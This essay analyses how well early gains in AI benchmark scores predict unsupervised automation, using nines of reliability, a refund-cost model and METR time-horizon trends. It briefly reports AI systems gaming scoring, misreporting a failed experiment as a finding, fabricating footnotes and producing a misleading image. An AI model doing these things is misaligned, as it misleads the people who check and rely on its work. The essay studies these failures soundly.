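# How reliably early rapid gains in AI capability predict later automation of a task

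## What counts as an early gain, and what counts as automation

A forecast of automation estimates when a machine will do a task well enough that nobody has to do it or check it any more. For AI systems, these forecasts mostly start from a score, which is the published share of test cases of the task that the system got right. That share has often risen from almost nothing to an impressive level within a few years, and the question is how well the rise predicts when people can stop doing and checking the task.

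Suppose a system's score on a task rises from 20% to 90% in two years. Its failure rate has fallen eightfold, from 80 cases in a hundred to 10. If the task requires 99.9%, the failure rate still has to fall another hundredfold, to one case in a thousand, even though the score is less than ten points short.

### Success rates, error rates and nines

The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, and the *error rate* is the share that fail. When the success rate is near 100%, a large improvement in reliability changes it very little. For example, going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate tenfold. Engineers therefore count *nines of reliability*, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. A system with error rate e has −log10(e) nines, which need not be a whole number.

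| Success rate | Error rate | Nines | Failures in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.1 | 8,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 |

Kevin Kelly illustrates this on his blog, The Technium, with household electricity. A supply that works 99.9% of the time is off for about a working day each year, and one that works 99.99% of the time is off for about an hour. He also repeats workplace folklore that each extra nine takes as much work as the one before. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, said the same of his years there in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He loosely recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, the system in the earlier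 example would need another three to five years, but driving is only one task, and the rule comes from engineers' experience rather than measurement.

An *early gain* is a fast rise in a system's average score on a task while the system still fails often. Roughly the first two rows of the table cover this stage.

### With a person checking, and without

How much an error rate matters depends on what happens to the errors. In *supervised automation*, the system does the task and a person checks each result or stands ready to step in. In *unsupervised automation*, the output takes effect without a person checking each case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It notes that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. According to the paper,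 an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system if it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest.

The question "When will AI automate this task?" has at least two answers, which may be years apart. The later one depends on the *required reliability*, the error rate below which automating the task without supervision is worthwhile.

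A task is also smaller than a job, so a forecast about a task can be right even if the job that included it continues in another form. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick says Anthropic's newest model is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He notes that even a model that fully met this standard would leave out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, research done with the freelance marketplace Upwork and published the same month, reports that clients are combining tasks in new ways as AI use grows (OpenAI sells the tools in question, so it is an interested party).

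### What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with an agreed scoring method. Its headline score is a mean, which doesn't show how results vary from case to case.

Two systems can both score 90% on the same 100 cases but fail in different ways. Suppose the first solves the same 90 cases on every run and always fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of solving each case on any run. If people can learn to recognise the ten cases the first system fails, it is usable today, because they can handle those ten themselves and leave it the rest. The second system could fail on any case, so people can't set its failures aside in advance, and it solves a given case five times in a row only 59% of the time.

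Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, computing its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. With enough runs, the first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal, but their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to rewording and calibration (whether a system that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time), rose only a little. It rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on assistant work. Some parts of reliability improved noticeably, including calibration and the rate of rule violations, but consistency across runs mostly did not.

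There are grounds for caution about this result, since the customer-service set had only 26 usable tasks and the researchers chose how to weight the overall score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark on which agents had run out of room to improve in accuracy, found in a small sample that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Near-perfect accuracy guarantees this, because a system that averages 99.9% cannot score below 0.996 on the consistency formula, whatever the pattern of its failures. Accuracy and consistency diverge at middling levels of accuracy, which is where early gains happen and where people make forecasts.

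A mean also gives every failure the same weight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as usually heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, the most common rule violation across all models was getting a charge or refund wrong, which is more serious than a badly formatted date because it costs somebody money.

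*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle of a benchmark. Researchers publish a benchmark that current models mostly fail, and scores climb until they flatten at around 90–95%. Researchers then attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the answer key and move on to something harder. The published record of AI progress therefore largely covers the first nine of reliability, meaning the rise to 90%.

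To see how models performed beyond a score of 95%, the team cleaned up fifteen such benchmarks. Faulty answer keys were partly to blame for the apparent failures. On most of the fifteen, bad questions or labels accounted for more than half of them. A well-known set of grade-school maths problems had more flawed questions than the errors models reported on it, so it could not have measured a reliable model. But models also made real mistakes. No model scored 100% on most of the cleaned sets, and most models gave a wrong answer when asked what got full of ink in a sentence about stirring coffee with a pen. Those models date from January 2025 and have long since been replaced, but the habit of retiring tests at 95% still matters for forecasting.

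### Vance's comparison with people

In an early statement of the problem, *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance asked why language and image models were improving so fast while self-driving cars seemed stuck. She argued that benchmarks measure average-case performance, whereas a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance, and people are extremely good at avoiding disasters.

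She starts from the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion, or ten nines of reliability. Top models on MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, levelled off at about 99.9% accuracy, and the test has only 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous, so it could hardly measure anything better. The best figure she had from a project aimed at worst-case behaviour was 99.997%. She did the same calculation for surgeons. Cosmetic surgery kills about one healthy patient in 300,000, so if each operation has 200 chances for a fatal mistake, an AI surgeon would need to be about 99.999998% reliable.

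Vance called these rough estimates, and commenters on her post challenged them. One objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since the next decision corrects most bad ones. I think this objection matters because it changes what the nines measure. The same death rate is ten nines per decision and eight per mile, and neither is comparable with misreading a digit, which hurts nobody. Others said that engineers have spent a century shaping roads, cars and operating theatres around human mistakes, so part of the reliability comes from the surroundings. Someone replied that this was true, but that a person in those surroundings is still more reliable than an AI system that cannot use them. A third objection concerned *deferral*, where a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. One commenter guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines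 on MNIST by answering "I don't know" to the confusing 0.2% of digits. Another accepted this for digits but doubted it for anything complicated.

This means the exact figures no longer hold, but the distinction between average and worst case still does. So does the idea that the *human baseline* (the error rate of the people who do the task now) should be measured on the same cases. Her example is now dated, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records.

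### Two simple views

One common view is that fast progress will continue, so automation is near. The best current evidence for it is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. The agents get real projects in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 and at 15.8% in July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) that it had reached 41.3% by 10 November. The Center says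 the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon be able to do all remote work.

The other view is that demonstrations mislead, so automation is far off. Karpathy told Patel that he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, thought the technology was very close, and is now "very unimpressed by demos". Developers choose what they show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved open problems in black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. The day after that launch, Fable 5.2 topped the freelance ranking but fell short of the professional on 58.7% of projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Sometimes the good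 impression is false. In July the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed.

Both sides can cite the Remote Labor Index. Its score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a remarkable sixteenfold gain, but it can double only once more. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, which is less than a quarter of the way to 10% on a logarithmic scale. A second professional would presumably also fail to match the first on some projects, so 100% is not the right bar. The Center calls the score an "automation rate", but people inspected every deliverable to produce it, so it measures what agents can do and doesn't show that anyone could leave their work unchecked. Welingelichte Kringen adds that the index includes no client conversations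 or projects lasting months.

The first view is more likely to be right if the error rate on the same realistic cases keeps falling by a similar factor each year after the score passes 90%, and if failures do little harm or the system flags them itself. It also helps if the task requires only low reliability. The second view is more likely if the error rate falls more slowly once the easy failures are gone, or if scores collapse when tidy instructions are replaced with real ones. Two tests from 2025 showed a large gap of this last kind. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* compares the freelance index with an OpenAI test that had detailed task specifications, on which raters preferred the leading model's work to the professional's in 47% of cases. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the instructions cannot account for the whole difference, but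 a forecaster who had seen only one of them would have been poorly informed.

A more basic disagreement is whether older cases are a useful guide to current AI. Patel suggested to Karpathy that self-driving teams spent much of their time building basic perception and common sense, which current models already have, so moving AI into a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was unsure how much of that work current models make unnecessary, and said they still have many gaps. If Patel is right, we should be able to observe newer systems starting unfamiliar tasks with more nines of reliability than their predecessors did, and adding further nines faster.

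Neither view includes a standard for how good the system has to be, and a forecaster can't get a date from a trend without one. The forecaster therefore starts with the error rate at which people could leave this particular task. The next step is to extend the trend in errors, rather than in points of score, while allowing for the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. The forecaster can then check the resulting date against past cases such as driving and radiology. Judging whether a given system is ready requires tests that look for failures nobody has yet seen, and somebody has to decide from the results whether to remove the person from the task.

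## How reliable the system must be before people can leave the task

"Will AI automate refund decisions?" is hard to forecast because people could disagree about the answer even after the event. For example, they might disagree about whether a shop has automated these decisions if its AI system settles small claims and passes the rest to staff. A checkable question specifies which cases count, what share of them the system has to handle, whether a person checks its decisions, what the work may cost, the deadline, and how reliable the system must be. Anyone who can put rough prices on the task can calculate the required reliability.

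### The refund example

Suppose an online shop pays an employee to read each refund request and decide it. The employee costs $4 a case and gets 1% of cases wrong. A wrong decision costs the shop $50. An AI system would cost $0.50 a case and get a share e of cases wrong. The shop could also have someone look over each of the system's decisions, which costs $1 a case and catches 90% of the errors. (All these figures are invented, and the $1 includes correcting whatever the checker catches.)

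The average cost of a case is the cost of handling it plus the error rate times the loss per error:

- Employee alone: 4 + 0.01 × 50 = $4.50
- System, unchecked: 0.50 + 50e
- System, checked: 0.50 + 1 + 0.1 × 50e = 1.50 + 5e

The unchecked system is cheaper than the employee when 0.50 + 50e is less than 4.50, which means an error rate below 8% (the replacement threshold). But the shop can also pay for the check. Dropping the check saves $1 and lets through errors that cost 45e, so it saves money overall only when 45e is less than 1, which means an error rate below 2.2% (the no-check threshold).

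| System's error rate | Employee alone | System, checked | System, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.50 | $2.50 | $10.50 |
| 8% | $4.50 | $1.90 | $4.50 |
| 5% | $4.50 | $1.75 | $3.00 |
| 2% | $4.50 | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| 1% | $4.50 | $1.55 | $1.00 |

At a 5% error rate, the unchecked system saves the shop $1.50 a case compared with the employee, but adding the check saves another $1.25. A forecaster who compared only the unchecked system with the employee would predict that people leave the task earlier than they would. For people to leave, the error rate must fall below the lower of the two thresholds, which here is 2.2%.

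In general, suppose the person costs h per case and has error rate b, the system costs s per case, and each error loses L. Suppose also that a check costs c and catches a share k of errors. The replacement threshold is then b + (h − s)/L, and the no-check threshold is c/(kL). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under that rule, review is worthwhile when its cost plus the expected loss from errors it misses is less than the expected loss from accepting the output unreviewed.

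Now suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000 instead of $50, and nothing else changes.

| Loss per error | Checked system beats employee | Unchecked system beats employee | Dropping the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | below 60% | below 8% | below 2.2% |
| $5,000 | below 10.5% | below 1.07% | below 0.022% |

The replacement threshold has moved close to the employee's 1% error rate, because a saving of $3.50 in handling costs is small compared with a $5,000 loss. The no-check threshold can fall below the employee's error rate, and here it falls to 0.022%, so the system has to make 45 times fewer errors than the employee before the shop should stop checking it.

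The same rule applies to the employee. Checking the employee's decisions costs $1 a case. When errors cost $5,000, the check would save $45 a case, so the shop should have been doing it all along, but when they cost $50, it would save only 45 cents and isn't worth it.

### Why supervised automation comes first

With a check, the system is worth having even at a 20% error rate, and it beats the employee at any error rate below 60%, so the shop can start using it during the early gain. The error rate then has to fall about 27-fold before the shop is better off without the check. That would take between two and four years at the pace Karpathy recalled from Tesla, which was two or three nines of reliability in five years.

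The shop also has less to gain from the second step, dropping the check. Bringing in the checked system can save up to $3 a case, but dropping the check saves at most the $1 it costs. A cautious manager might reasonably keep the check for some time after it starts to cost more than it saves.

These numbers depend on errors being cheap to fix. If every error the checker catches goes back to an employee for a new $4 decision, the checked system beats the employee only when its error rate is below 33%, although the threshold without a check barely changes (2.4%). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns in a note on the limits of its own measurements that fewer interventions may not reduce the work proportionately. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each one will take more labour. The checker may also catch fewer than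 90% of errors, since people who rarely see an error tend to become less attentive.

A shop can leave unchecked only the decisions that the system is most likely to have got right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tests this with a component that estimates how likely each of a model's answers is to be correct. The model was right 81% of the time overall. By accepting only answers above a certain score, the researchers could let 62.1% through unreviewed, and 95% of those were correct. Of the answers left for human review, 43% were wrong, so reviewers focused on the answers more likely to need correcting. Asking a language model to judge the answers worked much worse and let through only 0.5%.

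If 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, the system would be reliable enough to replace the refund shop's employee on those cases. But the shop would do better to check those answers too, because the error rate would still be above 2.2%.

### What moves the thresholds

The price of running the system has little effect on how reliable it must be. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the most accurate models got 82.5% of the test tasks right for less than $0.25 a task, and a cheaper model got 78% right for $0.03. If the refund system cost nothing to run, the replacement threshold would rise only from 8% to 9%, and the no-check threshold would not change.

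The loss per error matters a great deal, and a single average can hide differences between errors. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) separately counts the fraud that a system approves, the legitimate payments it blocks, and the fraud it stops that human reviewers would have missed. A refund system can likewise pay a false claim or refuse an honest customer who then shops elsewhere. Because the loss also depends on the size of the claim, the shop could stop checking small claims while people keep reading the large ones. For a mixed workload, this partial automation may last for years.

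Errors also do less harm when someone can undo them. If the shop could correct any wrong decision for $10, with no other loss, the replacement threshold would rise to 36% and the no-check threshold to 11%. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho describes an error that could have become impossible to undo. He asked an AI agent to copy a finished article into a newsletter platform, and the agent made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Fixing the footnotes in a draft takes a few minutes, but nobody could have recalled the email once it was sent.

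*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of verification includes the time an error remains undetected, which can be years for a venture capital investment. It adds that checking relies on scarce human expertise, so checking may not get cheaper the way computing does. Fortune (2026) reports that two reports Deloitte produced in 2025 for government clients in Australia and Canada contained many fabrications. A client who has to trace every reference to find the false ones loses much of the benefit of paying for a report.

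When checks are cheap, supervised automation becomes attractive sooner but also lasts longer. If checking a refund decision cost 10 cents instead of $1, dropping the check would save money only if the error rate were below 0.22%. Checks are cheapest when mistakes are obvious. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) found that 76% of a system's checks on application forms needed no manual validation, including checks the system got obviously wrong, such as by misplacing a digit.

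Now suppose the check costs $3 and catches only half the errors. The checked system then costs 3.50 + 25e, which is less than the employee costs only when the error rate is below 4%. At that level the unchecked system is cheaper still, so supervised automation is never the cheapest option. The system doesn't save the shop money until its error rate falls to 8%, at which point it can work without checks.

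Unlike human review, software checks don't keep a person on the task. If an automatic test catches nine in ten errors and sends those cases to staff, only a tenth as many errors take effect, which adds a nine of reliability. A refund system that is wrong 20% of the time would then let through errors in only 2% of all cases.

People may also tolerate a machine's errors less than a person's. If customers or newspapers object more to a wrong refusal when software made it, the same mistake costs the shop more. If it costs twice as much, the replacement threshold falls from 8% to 4% and the no-check threshold from 2.2% to 1.1%. In the $5,000 version, the replacement threshold falls to 0.54%, so the system has to be nearly twice as reliable as the employee even though it is cheaper. This penalty is hard to estimate in advance, and it could shrink as people get used to such systems.

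### Wording the forecast

With a required reliability in hand, the vague question about refunds can become something like this:

*By 31 December 2029, will at least one online retailer with over a million refund requests a year let an AI system settle at least 80% of them, with nobody reviewing a decision before it takes effect, at a lower cost per case than its staff (losses from errors included), and with an error rate below 2.2% on a random sample that independent reviewers decide afresh?*

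A forecaster can put a probability on this outcome, and others can later check whether it happened. The 80% requirement rules out a system that settles only the easiest tenth of requests, and the limit on the error rate prevents a retailer from meeting the target by accepting bad decisions.

The share of cases a system handles without a person and its error rate have to appear separately. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) defines the automation rate as the chance that a system releases an answer to a new task instead of passing it to a person, and measures the error rate only among released answers. Lowering the threshold for release can raise the automation rate without improving the answers. The "automation rate" that the Center for AI Safety reports for freelance projects is a success rate, so the two aren't comparable.

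A benchmark score would be easier to look up than a retailer's records, but it would measure something different. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they say high scores would not imply that AI could do the corresponding professions from end to end, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

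Ho's article on his own job is a good model of a forecast about real work. He chose three tasks that people at Epoch had actually done, and counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough that he would want to use it. The AI had to succeed on its first try, although for writing an article it could have two rounds of comments. In February 2026 he gave these odds:

| Task | By the end of 2026 | Even odds |
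|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

The test is weak because Ho is also the judge and because one successful attempt doesn't show how often the system would succeed. An agent that copies articles correctly 60% of the time is more likely than not to pass, but Epoch couldn't let it publish unsupervised. These are forecasts of capability, and a forecast of unsupervised use would need many attempts and a stated error rate.

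### Why people still do short tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its note, METR warns that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated. It says that tasks where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

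The note does not derive this figure, but the refund formula gives a similar one when both conditions apply. With the $5,000 loss and the poor check, which costs $3 and catches half the errors, the system costs 3.50 + 2,500e, against $54 for the employee. The system is therefore cheaper only if its error rate is below 2%. If the shop checks the employee's decisions in the same way, that threshold falls to 1.1%. Either way, a system with a 95% success rate would be no use for this task, even with supervision.

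Recent models fall short of 98% on some professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test of financial and data analysis, its new model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. Even if the model failed only once on each of the other questions, it would have been correct on 92.5% of attempts overall.

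Shortly before Ho (2025) wrote *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, METR found that the best models could do software tasks of about an hour half the time. Most emails take less than an hour, yet people were still writing them. Ho gave three explanations, one of which was reliability. The length of task that models can do half the time has grown a great deal since then, but his explanations don't depend on the exact figure.

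A time horizon measured on software may not carry over to other work. Ho cites a colleague's point that a horizon based on chess would have had computers of the early 1990s working for hours or days on end. He says that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, but admits he doesn't know the right level in general, which weakens the argument. The refund example suggests there is no general level, because the same system could be ready for $50 decisions and far from ready for $5,000 ones.

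His other reason is that models lack context. A model can write a fluent email, but it has no information about what two colleagues agreed over lunch or which opportunities the sender would turn down. Supplying that context might mean recording people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. It can also use up the savings from automation. If an employee had to spend $3.50 worth of time explaining each refund case to the system, the system would cost as much as the employee, and the replacement threshold would fall from 8% to 1%.

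One objection to Ho is that people fail too. In METR's data, people who attempted hour-long tasks succeeded only about half the time. Ho replies that many of them lacked the expertise, or gave up because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of the error rate of someone who does the task for a living, and that error rate is the human baseline that belongs in the formula.

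Epoch's later tests fit this account. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria for the institute's own tasks, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. One model set up an experiment so badly that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding. A reviewer would have to check the set-up to notice the mistake. The team dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step, presumably because a person can see at a glance whether a chart is wrong.

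### Whether most jobs are like driving

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that people read too much into the slow progress of self-driving cars. Writing in 2023, after losing a series of bets on driverless taxis, he wrote that driving differs from most jobs because most of it is easy and the important part is avoiding mistakes in rare, dangerous moments. Software engineers, for instance, can think carefully and test their code instead of making a long series of snap judgments they can't check. He also thought that in many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as chances to make mistakes.

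The formula largely supports his claim that driving is unusual. A person who supervises a taxi has to sit in it and be ready to take over, which costs about as much as driving it, so taxis lack the cheap supervised stage that helps the refund system so much. Accidents also cause enormous losses. Suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million and removing the driver saves $1 a mile. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so the replacement threshold, counting deaths alone, would be eleven times the human rate, which already requires about seven nines of reliability per mile. The public would hardly accept a taxi eleven times as deadly as a human driver just because it was cheaper, so the real requirement is even stricter.

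Refund decisions need 90% to 99% reliability, and many office tasks are probably closer to refunds than to driving in the reliability they require. For these tasks, Christiano's objection is a good reason to expect useful automation much sooner than the history of driverless cars suggests.

It is a weaker reason to expect people to leave the task altogether. Even with only $50 at stake, the refund system has to be right 97.8% of the time before the shop should stop checking it. How much harm a software failure does also varies more than his example implies. Karpathy told Patel that the serious consequences of failure that held back self-driving also exist in software engineering, though not in a lot of casual coding with AI. Tests and an easy way to reverse a change can make many more errors tolerable in an internal tool, but they help much less if a bug exposes customers' data before anyone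 notices.

Christiano thought that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and that this is true throughout machine learning. For the refund system to be good enough, its error rate has to fall from 10%, where benchmarks tend to flatten out, to 2.2%. In the $5,000 version, it has to fall 450-fold, to 0.022%.

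## Extrapolating the early trend

Suppose the refund system got 40% of cases wrong two years ago, 20% a year ago and 10% today. The shop can drop the check once the error rate falls below 2.2%, or below 0.022% if each error costs $5,000. To predict when the rate will reach either threshold, a forecaster has to assume that some quantity will keep changing at the same pace, and the predicted date depends heavily on which quantity they choose.

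| What continues at its average pace | Error rate reaches 2.2% | Error rate reaches 0.022% |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises 15 points a year | 6 months | 8 months |
| Odds of success grow 2.45-fold a year | 1.8 years | 6.9 years |
| Error rate halves every year | 2.2 years | 8.8 years |

The forecast based on percentage points is useless, because the same line passes 100% shortly after eight months. Any percentage score must flatten as it nears 100%, so forecasters use scales with no ceiling. One is the logarithm of the error rate, on which going from 90% to 99% reliability is the same distance as going from 99% to 99.9%. Another is *log-odds*, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. The refund system's odds have gone from 1.5 to 4 to 9. They grew faster than the error rate fell because successes were also becoming more common. Once nearly every case succeeds, that effect disappears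 and halving the error rate roughly doubles the odds.

The two scales disagree much more when the score starts low. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. If the log-odds keep rising at that pace, the score will reach 90% in about nine months. If the error rate instead keeps falling by the same proportion each month, reaching 90% will take about three and a half years. Log-odds has described the rise better so far, because its monthly pace increased by only about half after the intermediate score of 15.8% in July 2026, while the pace in log error increased more than fivefold. But no score on this index is above 41.3% yet, so we can't tell which scale will work near the top.

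### How METR measures a time horizon

Both scales still tie a forecast to one test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this is a problem over longer periods because scores on a test can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale, based on how long each task takes a person.

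The version of the task suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take a person seconds, 157 are longer problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five are research-engineering problems meant to take an expert about a day. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR notes that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time.

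Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People check suspicious passes, in case the system exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Next, METR fits a curve to the results for each system separately. In the notation of METR's description of the model, t is the human time for a task, h is the system's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

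log-odds of success = β × ln(h / t)

When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the system succeeds half the time. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a horizon of roughly 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

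The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

A model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks can solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody considering GPT-5 for a particular two-hour task would have needed to try it on that task to find out whether it would succeed.

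### The measured trend

In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Later models have gone well beyond those in the study:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
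| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(All but the last row come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.)

In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the test tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same.

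The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate the upper and lower limits of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

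METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published its newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the assessment's main figures: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and lack an uncertainty interval, so they are less solid than the January ones, but they suggest that the fast pace since 2024 has continued.

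### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log2(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. The table counts from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Wait | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 16 months | June 2027 |
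| 196 days | since 2019 | 24 to 25 months | early 2028 |

Extrapolating from the November figures gives April 2027, which is inside this range. Going from a 40-hour week to a month takes 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. METR's original trend line had pointed to 2030.

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were half the estimate, the forecast would slip by one doubling time, or three to six months. METR found that dropping the tasks whose text is public cuts the estimate from 12 hours to just over seven, which delays the forecast by about three months at the middle rate. But the estimate's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so at the same rate the wait could be anywhere from 6 to 22 months.

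The forecast wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, so an error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. This is why a main contributor to the original study writes, in METR's note on the limits of the method, that he cares more about the slope of the long-run trend than about any model's exact horizon. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

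It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean in practice. All of METR's tasks up to early 2026 were self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. One question in the same note is whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the job entirely alone. None of the tasks involved interacting with a person, so the measurements can't show which.

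### Which curve to continue

A straight line through the logarithm of the horizon assumes exponential growth. METR compared this with a straight line through the horizon itself and with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data imply very different ceilings. The second is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it also means that a forecaster could hardly tell from the data that a ceiling was near.

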